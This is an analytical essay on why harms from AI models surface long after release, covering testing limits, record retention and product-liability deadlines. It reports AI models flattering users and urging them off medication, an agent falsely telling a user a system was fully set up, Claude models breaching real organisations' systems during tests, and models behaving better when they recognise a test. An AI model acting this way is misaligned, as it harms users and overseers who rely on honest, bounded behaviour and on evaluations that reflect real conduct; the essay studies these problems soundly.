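Developers test a new model before release, while they can still retrain it or hold it back without affecting the public. These tests can only find harms that surface during testing or that the testers can predict from what they see. Some harms take weeks or months to develop.

If a harm escapes every test and surfaces after release, the developer can still withdraw the model, with some damage to its business and reputation. In this respect, a release date differs from the end of a clawback period, after which an employer can no longer recover a bonus. But by the time the harm surfaces, people may have used the model for months, and withdrawing it does not undo what they did on its advice.

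### What a test can observe

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes several checks it runs before release. It tests the model on fixed sets of questions, and its own experts talk to the model to see how it behaves. Its safety tests, which can block a release, mostly cover direct harm by malicious users. Finally, it runs a small user trial like the one described earlier. This trial is the only one of these checks in which people might act on the model's answers.

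Many safety tests are lists of harmful requests. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two common lists, of 440 and 313 requests, to measure how often models responded safely. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, take longer. The cybersecurity tests discussed later in this section took about 10 to 34 hours of active work per run.

Running more tests helps find rare harms but not slow ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. A tester who reads 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Now suppose a chatbot gives good advice every time, but after two months some users no longer make decisions without it. Even a million one-hour tests would not detect this, because each test ends long before the dependence develops.

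Faults in AI-written code can also take months to appear. An AI agent might write payroll software in May that pays everyone correctly for eleven months, then fails in April because it mishandles the end of the tax year. A tester can find this fault sooner by running the software with an April date, but has no similar way to speed up the development of a person's reliance on a chatbot.

Users of AI-written software may also discover a fault late because the agent has told them that everything works. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit user whose agent repeatedly told them that a system was connected and fully set up. When the user tested the system, they found that part of it had never been set up. The fault existed from the start, so the delay in finding it depended on when someone checked.

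### Harms that build up over many conversations

*Position*, the paper that calls for models optimised for well-being, argues that single-session tests miss harms that build up over time. Each reply may look acceptable, but many small nudges can gradually entrench a false belief or make the user less confident about acting alone. Families of people harmed in this way describe weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal and lost sleep, sometimes ending in an emergency. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that flattering models made people more dependent on those models.

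The families' accounts, which come from news reports, make it plausible that such harms take weeks to develop. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how common the harms are or how much the chatbot contributed. A mental health crisis may also lead someone to use a chatbot more. Better evidence would come from a study that randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to none, and followed them for months.

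Frequent updates would complicate even that study. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A six-month study of ordinary users would cover two or three versions, and researchers could not easily tell which one had caused a harm. They could keep everyone on the first version to get a reliable result, but by the end the public would no longer be using that model.

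Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, points out that auditors usually test a model with no memory of earlier conversations, whereas a personalised chatbot adapts to each user over time. After a year of use, the chatbot may behave quite differently from the one the auditor examined. OpenAI has seen some cases in which memory made flattery worse, but has no evidence that this happens in general.

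Users also change. In Cha's example, someone enjoys receiving food recommendations based on their culture, then learns more about stereotyping and starts to find them reductive, even though the recommendations may not have changed. An auditor could note in advance that some people would object, but could not observe this person's change of mind in a single session. Cha discusses harms that people can recognise and report, and does not measure how long they take to surface.

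### When developers publish their evaluations

A developer can also publish an evaluation long after release, even if the harm was measurable from the start. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 sets of documents that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers, for coverage of seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data.

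Of the developers' own evaluations counted, 1,302, or 87%, appeared at release and 191 appeared afterwards. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Mistral Large appeared between about six months and a year and a half after release.

The 87% probably overstates how much evaluation developers publish at release. The number 1,302 is exactly 186 times seven, so it seems to include every topic that a developer left blank. Reuel and colleagues scored each topic from 0 to 3 for detail, giving at least 1 for any mention of an evaluation. Their quarterly figures imply an average score of about 0.56 at release, so at most about 730 of the 1,302 can contain even a vague mention. If all 191 later ones contain something, the share published at release would be 79% or less.

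Some later evaluations are also missing because they had not been done when data collection ended. Reuel and colleagues stopped collecting documents in October 2025, and a quarter of the models in their data had come out that year. Any evaluation of those models that took 18 months would have come too late to be included. The PRA's figures on problems at British banks have the same weakness.

The survey measures delays in publishing, which differ from discovery lags. Mistral could have measured the energy it used for training as soon as training finished. Commercial priorities explain some of the delays and gaps. An AI company employee told the researchers that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

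The developers' later evaluations tended to be more comprehensive than those at release, but they were less useful because many customers had already chosen a model. The survey left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so its percentages don't show when developers publish those results.

### How OpenAI missed the flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's tests did not detect the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but users noticed it within days. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and some were researching emotional reliance, but nobody had added a test for flattery to the release process. The experts who thought the model seemed slightly off were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery.

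OpenAI had also tested the update's changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. They included better use of memory, more recent data and the new reward based on thumbs ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

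| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, date the update to the third week of April, a few days earlier than OpenAI does. They say that users soon complained online that the model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By either set of dates, OpenAI reversed the update within about two weeks.

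People discovered this problem unusually fast because the flattery affected them whatever they used ChatGPT for, so many saw it at once, and examples were often funny or shocking enough to share. The blogger Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. A fault that affected only a few users, or that looked dull in a screenshot, would have attracted much less attention.

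Discovering the behaviour quickly may also not reveal all of its effects. If someone stopped taking a medicine on ChatGPT's advice that weekend, their health might have worsened weeks later, after OpenAI had restored the old version. Even a short fault can reach many people. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but not how many received the update.

Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". The company has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression. It was also adding tests for flattery and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. The added tests will help it catch flattery, but only the volunteer trials seem likely to help with harms that develop slowly, and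 only if they last long enough.

### Collecting reports from users

Dai and colleagues argue that developers and regulators should not rely on complaints going viral. They propose a permanent system to which anyone affected by an AI product can report a specific bad experience. The organisation running it would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged, because a single bad answer might be a fluke but hundreds of similar reports would suggest a fault in the product.

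American health agencies already do this with vaccines. Patients and doctors report possible side effects, and the agencies check whether any occurs more often than usual. For example, they received reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. A hospital might similarly collect reports about AI software that writes up doctors' appointments, and learn that it tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the developer.

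Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases mostly collect news stories about many products, so it is hard to detect a pattern in any one product. Anthropic groups Claude conversations by subject to learn how people use Claude, but users do not mark which conversations went badly.

Rowe and colleagues looked for early warnings by using an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about AI. The model flagged about 575,000 as describing harm from AI. In a check of 100 posts, about 30% of those the model had flagged did not describe such harm, so the true number may be nearer 400,000. Many described ordinary frustration, but 14% concerned psychological distress, a category that includes dependence on AI.

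Reddit posts about AI agents acting without permission or creating security risks rose steeply in early 2026, as such agents became widely available. This shows that Reddit can reveal a new kind of complaint fairly quickly. It is much less useful for measuring how common a harm is, because its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

A post's date also does not show how long a harm took to surface. Someone who complains in June might be describing advice from that morning or from the previous year. A purpose-built reporting system could ask when the AI gave the answer or did the work and when the person noticed the problem. With enough reports, researchers could estimate how long different harms take to surface, much as PRA staff did for bank failures.

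Such estimates would still miss people who never realise that anything is wrong. In the study of Claude conversations described earlier, people who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average, and they would have no reason to file a report. To find them, researchers would have to contact and check a sample of users, whether or not anyone had complained.

Reporting also takes effort and may require people to reveal private conversations. Cha worries that this burden would fall mainly on minority users, who would have to keep explaining to AI companies why an answer harmed them. If they stopped reporting, the lack of complaints would make the AI look safe even if it were still harming them.

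### Months between an incident and its discovery

The dates of Anthropic's 2026 incidents are unusually clear, and the delays were much longer than with GPT-4o. During cybersecurity tests before release, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three incidents the company found, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth.

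| | First three incidents | Fourth incident |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | From April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Discovered by Anthropic | 24 July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Disclosed to the public | 30 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Time from event to discovery | About three to four months for the earliest | About six to eight months |
| Time from discovery to disclosure | Six days | One to six weeks |

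These harms began while the tests were running, when the models gained access, and the records of what the models did were available from then on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews after the fact and on only a sample of test records. Of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, Anthropic could reach two, and neither had noticed.

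On 21 July OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped from a test and accessed another company's systems. This prompted Anthropic to begin its own review on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents that nobody had noticed for months.

That first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some records. Anthropic found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A company that deleted its test records after six months could not have found the January incident in August, so a limit on how long developers keep records can also limit how long they have to discover an incident.

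Understanding the cause took longer still. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. If someone's liability had depended on which explanation was right, six weeks of the liability period would have passed before the company revised its explanation.

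Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal that the problem was this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity test with this mixture of real and simulated features and no permitted solution. After the incidents, it simulated one of them. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic warns that these rates do not predict what happens in ordinary use, because the simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour. But a test that finds the problem in most runs could probably have found it before release, if anyone had built it by then.

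By the end of August, Anthropic had added a monitor that can stop a model and alert a person if the model tries to leave the test environment during a test. This could cut the time it takes to discover that kind of behaviour from months to moments. It would not help with a user's growing reliance on a model, because that involves no single action to stop.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can end before a slow harm appears, even if the model behaves exactly as it will after release. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, testers see behaviour that users will not get, and a longer test would not necessarily help.

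Fan and colleagues studied whether 17 models from several developers behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. They sent each model harmful requests, varied how much information it had about whether it was in a test, and used another model to look for signs of recognition in its written reasoning. Some models recognised the test, and they tended to respond more safely when they did. This was more common in larger models and in those that reason at length before answering, and having a memory of earlier conversations also made it more common.

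The models still recognised tests fairly rarely when they had no hints. On one of the two sets of requests, no model showed signs of recognition in more than 12% of cases. But these models are now old, and the pattern suggests that more capable ones would recognise tests more often. The method also misses any recognition that a model does not put into words.

Fan and colleagues do not assume that a model behaves better in tests on purpose. A model trained on human writing has seen many examples of students and job candidates adapting to an examiner, and may have learned the same habit. It would then behave better whenever a conversation resembled a test, without aiming to pass one. Users would face the same risk either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

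In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the models often mistook real systems for part of a simulation and behaved worse than they should have in the real world. In the later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, every run with a severely harmful action involved a model that seemed to believe some part of the situation was fake. So believing that a situation is a test can make a model look safer when it receives harmful requests, and more dangerous when its task is to attack a computer. Testers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that models always behave better when they think they are being tested.

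Neither Fan and colleagues nor Anthropic documented a model deliberately holding back a harm until an evaluation period had ended. The tests by Fan and colleagues required an immediate answer, so there was no closing date to wait for. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is evidence against deliberate timing in those incidents, but it doesn't rule out deliberate timing in other models.

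To test whether a model delays harmful behaviour until monitoring ends, researchers could use much the same method as for bankers. They could give copies of the model different end dates for monitoring, in a simulation where it could do no real damage, and see whether harmful behaviour moved with the date. A positive result would be strong evidence, but a negative one would be weaker because the model might recognise the simulation. A negative result would also provide little evidence about the influence-seeking systems Christiano described, since they would not be waiting for a date.

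## Who answers for an AI model's harm after it is retired

A developer retires a model by ending people's access to it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but people who had followed its advice still lived with the results. Code also outlasts the model that wrote it. The payroll software in the earlier example would fail in April even if the developer had retired the model in January.

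Developers retire models partly to save money. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. OpenAI's official reason for retiring GPT-4o was declining traffic, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had also found the model's harms difficult to contain. Retirement can itself cause harm. Rowe and colleagues found a growing number of Reddit posts about grief over discontinued AI companions.

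A developer remains responsible for what a model did in service after retiring it, just as a carmaker remains responsible for cars it no longer builds. But retirement can make harm harder to discover and prove, because the developer stops receiving new complaints about the model and has less reason to keep its records.

### Weights, logs and test records

Suppose someone sues over a chatbot's dangerous answer five years after the developer retired the model. A saved conversation shows what the model wrote, but not how often it gave such answers. An expert with the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, could find out by running the same conversation 1,000 times. If 300 of the answers were dangerous, it would be hard to call the original a fluke.

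The expert would need the right version of the model, its standing instructions and anything it had stored about the user. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that the name alone would not identify the version. Test records could then show whether the developer knew about the problem.

| Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Weights of Anthropic's public models | At least as long as the company exists |
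| OpenAI's temporary chats and business customers' outputs | 30 days, before a court order in May 2025 |
| Automatic logs of high-risk systems, under the EU's AI Act | At least 6 months |
| Technical documents for high-risk systems, including test reports, under the same Act | 10 years after release |
| Unredacted versions of published safety documents, under California law | 5 years |

Anthropic made its promise in November 2025, and the promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on. When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the answers with its own analysis. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. The blogger thezvi wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*,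 that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

Anthropic gives four reasons for the policy: safety, users' attachment to particular models, research, and the possible welfare of the models. It does not list legal evidence as a reason, and the promise does not cover users' conversations. The promise could also lapse if the company failed, when injured people might already be struggling to get compensation.

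Conversations are harder to keep because many users want them deleted. The New York Times and other publishers brought a copyright case against OpenAI and asked the court to make it preserve everything. In January 2025 the judge refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, according to the order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that a few days later she refused to narrow the order.

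Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the 13 May order included temporary chats, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The order could therefore have saved temporary chats going back to about 13 April, including those from the days of the flattering GPT-4o update. Willison adds that the general duty ended on 9 October 2025, although the logs already saved remained accessible. Some of the evidence about GPT-4o may therefore have survived only because of an unrelated lawsuit by newspapers.

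American courts generally expect companies to preserve relevant evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. This duty doesn't help if a company deleted the evidence before anyone knew of the harm. Even when a victim acts quickly, the two sides may disagree about what to keep. In a suit over a GPT-4o user accused of stalking, the woman suing asked a court to make OpenAI retain his full chat logs. Her lawyers said that OpenAI agreed to suspend his account but refused her other requests, according to AIChief's *OpenAI sued*.

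### Laws on records and incident reports

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems. These systems include the AI in many medical devices but not ordinary chatbots. The Act requires developers to keep documents for ten years but logs for a minimum of only six months, so a developer could have a complete set of test reports and no record of what its system told a particular patient.

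California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Because the period starts at discovery, the requirement could apply to an incident that surfaces years after a model is retired. But it mainly covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, along with some cases of stolen weights, loss of control and deception by a model. One person's suicide after talking to a chatbot would not normally qualify. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so injured people cannot sue under it.

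New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 also required them to keep detailed test records while a model was deployed and for five years after its retirement, but later amendments rewrote the law to resemble California's. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which could find missing records while a model is still in use.

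Congress has passed nothing comparable. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with no legal force, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Two deadlines for one injury

People who want compensation usually have to sue within a limitation period, which starts when they learn of the harm and its cause, or reasonably should have. Many laws also set a final cut-off, counted from a fixed event such as the product's sale or release, regardless of what the injured person knows. British clawback works like a final cut-off because the period runs from the date of the award.

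The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets two time limits on claims. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for them to sue within ten.

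The new rules apply to products released after 8 December 2026. The original text applied them to products released after 9 December, which left those released on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one until a correction in May 2026. Under the directive's introduction, software is a product even when people use it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Claimants do not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

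Suppose an app uses an AI model to calculate patients' daily doses of a medicine. It sets one patient's dose slightly too high, which slowly damages her kidneys. Suppose also that the app counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act and that the Act's retention rules apply throughout.

| Date | What happens | What it means for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Developer releases the app in the EU | The 10-year and 25-year periods start |
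| June 2028 | The app sets the dose too high | She has no symptoms |
| December 2028 | Six months have passed | The developer may delete the June logs |
| March 2029 | Developer retires the model and the app | Her deadlines do not change |
| March 2037 | The 10-year period ends | The developer may destroy the technical documents |
| May 2038 | Doctors trace the damage to the app | Her three years start |
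| May 2041 | The three years end | She can no longer sue |
| March 2052 | The 25-year period ends | Even an undiscovered injury gives no claim |

The patient can still sue in 2038 because her injury was slow to appear, but the developer may have destroyed the logs in 2029 and the documents in 2037. The AI Act's ten-year period for keeping documents matches the ordinary cut-off for claims but is 15 years shorter than the extended one.

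Discovering the damage earlier could leave her with less time. If her doctors had found the cause in May 2036, she could have sued before March 2037, so the extension would probably not apply. She would have had ten months to sue, compared with three years if they had found it in 2038.

The extension covers only personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. If the app had instead erased her family photographs, her claim would have ended in March 2037. The directive would not cover a purely financial loss from a chatbot's bad pension advice, however soon she found it.

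If a developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a plausible claim, the court must presume that the product was defective. But this duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that lawfully deleted its logs years earlier may escape the presumption. The court can still presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer may challenge that presumption and could use preserved weights to do so, which means keeping old models can help developers as well as claimants.

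Retirement can also affect what a developer should have known. A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at release or while the developer controlled the product. If it runs the model on its own computers, that control probably ends at retirement. If researchers first discovered the danger in 2031, the developer in the example, which retired its model in 2029, might have a defence, but one that kept a similar model running until 2032 probably would not. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances.

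Changes to a model may restart the ten-year period. Baker McKenzie (2025) gives a software update and an AI system's continued learning as examples. Minor updates do not count. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, a change counts only if it goes beyond what the developer foresaw in its first risk assessment and makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. The restarts end when the model is retired, so the last qualifying change could set the final cut-off.

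GPT-4o was released too early to be covered by the new directive. European claims over it fall under the 1985 version, which has the same three-year and ten-year periods but no 25-year extension. Lawyers have also long disputed whether the 1985 version covers software, which it does not mention.

The developer may no longer exist when a harm surfaces. Under the new directive, an injured person can also claim against a company that built the defective model into its own product, or one that substantially modified the model and sold the result. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. When everyone responsible is insolvent or gone, member states may pay compensation from a public or industry scheme, but they don't have to.

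### For and against a final cut-off

According to Tulibacka (2025) in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, the main arguments for final cut-offs are that they give companies certainty, prevent trials after the evidence has deteriorated, and let companies close their books and buy affordable insurance. Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive* also emphasises certainty and insurance.

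The insurance argument depends more on uncertainty about the number of late claims than on their size. At 5% interest, an insurer could pay a £1 million claim in 25 years by setting aside about £295,000 today. But nobody has used a modern chatbot for 25 years, so an insurer can't estimate how many such claims to expect.

The argument from lost evidence is weaker for AI models than for most products. Witnesses forget and machines wear out, but preserved weights should behave much as they did in service if someone also keeps the software needed to run them. Anthropic calls preserving the weights "a small and low-cost first step". Keeping every chat for 25 years, however, would put millions of people's privacy at risk for the sake of a few possible lawsuits.

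The case against cut-offs is that a claim can expire before the injured person could have known about it. *Howald Moor v Switzerland* (2014) concerned a man whose cancer appeared decades after he was exposed to asbestos. Swiss courts rejected his claim because the ten-year limit had passed, and the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his right of access to a court. A cut-off also gives companies less reason to prevent slow harms, much as a fixed clawback period does for bankers.

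The EU's own court reached a different result in March 2026. *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) describes the case of a French woman who received a vaccine in 2003 and reported symptoms from 2004. Doctors diagnosed a muscle disease in 2008, but an expert inquiry in 2016 could not establish that the vaccine had caused it. She sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, in 2020, 17 years after the injection.

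The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had thought the ten-year cut-off violated the right to an effective remedy for people whose illness was still getting worse, the Court of Justice of the European Union reported in June 2025. She also thought the three-year period should start only when the illness stabilised. The judges instead upheld the cut-off, partly because a claimant can stop the ten years from running out by starting proceedings in time. They confirmed that the three years start once the damage has definitively appeared and the claimant knows, or should know, of the defect and the producer.

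That reasoning works better for someone who is already ill than for someone with no symptoms. The French woman was diagnosed about five years before the cut-off, but the patient with the dosing app had no reason to sue before March 2037. The 25-year extension would help her, but some diseases take even longer to appear. Tulibacka adds that the directive does not define latency, so national courts may disagree about who qualifies.

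The court also confirmed that injured people can bring a separate claim under national law if the company was at fault, for example because it kept a product on the market after learning that it was dangerous. French law allows more time for these claims, and they can outlast the ten-year cut-off, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of limitation periods under the PLD* (2026). But the claimant must prove fault, which is difficult without old test records and internal messages.

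If courts allowed people to wait until a worsening illness stabilised, Tulibacka would consider requiring them to notify the manufacturer early. With early notice, an AI developer could also learn which conversations and model version to preserve, without having to keep everyone's chats. But people who did not know they had been harmed would still be unable to give notice.

Britain has kept the ten-year cut-off without the EU's new extension. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, plans to consult on product liability. Dilworth expects it may consider a longer period.

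### The GPT-4o lawsuits

The lawsuits over GPT-4o began before OpenAI retired it. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their son Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. By the end of January 2026 a California judge had allowed 13 suits to proceed together, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026). The organisation, which represents many of the plaintiffs, called it "no coincidence" that OpenAI had announced the retirement a day earlier.

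The closeness of the dates is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive. Retiring a model could limit future claims by preventing new injuries, but it would not remove existing claims. American courts generally bar people from using a later safety measure as proof of negligence, to avoid discouraging companies from fixing dangerous products. California makes an exception for some product claims that do not depend on negligence.

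Retirement does not seem to have stopped people from suing. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that the company had asked the judge to defer to similar cases in California's state courts. In June, four months after GPT-4o was retired, Michael Lines sued over his attempted suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes what GPT-4o wrote to him on the day of the attempt, so at least part of the conversation had survived.

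The California cases, which Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes as arising from GPT-4o, were still at an early stage that summer. In August a judge approved the team of lawyers leading them (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Disputes about old versions, test results or missing logs may not arise until the two sides exchange evidence and experts try to reproduce what the model did.

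OpenAI faced another 13 complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026: eight from state attorneys general, four from individuals and one proposed class action over children's data (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They can support this accusation with OpenAI's public statements and whistleblowers' accounts, so they may not need to run an old model.

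None of this tests how the law handles a harm that surfaces many years later. Lines sued about two years after GPT-4o's release, when people still had their conversations and the staff who built it were easier to find. California generally allows two years for personal injury claims, sometimes counted from when the harm is discovered, and has no general final deadline for claims over defective products. Some other states do, and in Texas it is usually 15 years after the sale, so no claim over GPT-4o could have reached it.

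### Staff who sell their shares or leave

A developer may remain liable for 10 or 25 years, but the people who decided to release the model may bear little of the cost. No general law requires AI developers to defer staff pay or recover it when a model causes harm. The American clawback rule applies to developers listed on a stock exchange, but it requires them to recover pay only after an accounting error, not after releasing a dangerous model.

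Staff at private companies can sometimes sell shares long before a harm surfaces. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. CNBC had reported that sellers had to have held their shares for more than two years. The sale came 17 months after GPT-4o's release and less than two months after the Raines sued. An employee who worked on GPT-4o and had received shares in early 2023 could therefore have sold some of them before a court had decided whether the model was defective.

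This does not show that anyone sold because of the lawsuits or released the model early to raise the share price. We lack evidence on AI developers comparable to that from the earlier studies of executives' vesting dates.

Leaving a company does not end personal legal responsibility. The Raines sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. But a claim against an individual requires evidence of what that person did, and companies often cover their employees' legal costs.

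Employees who keep their shares lose money if the company has to pay compensation, but usually not much. At a company worth $500 billion, a $1 billion judgment would reduce its value by 0.2% if investors reacted only to the payment itself. An employee with $5 million of shares would lose $10,000, and one who had already sold would lose nothing.
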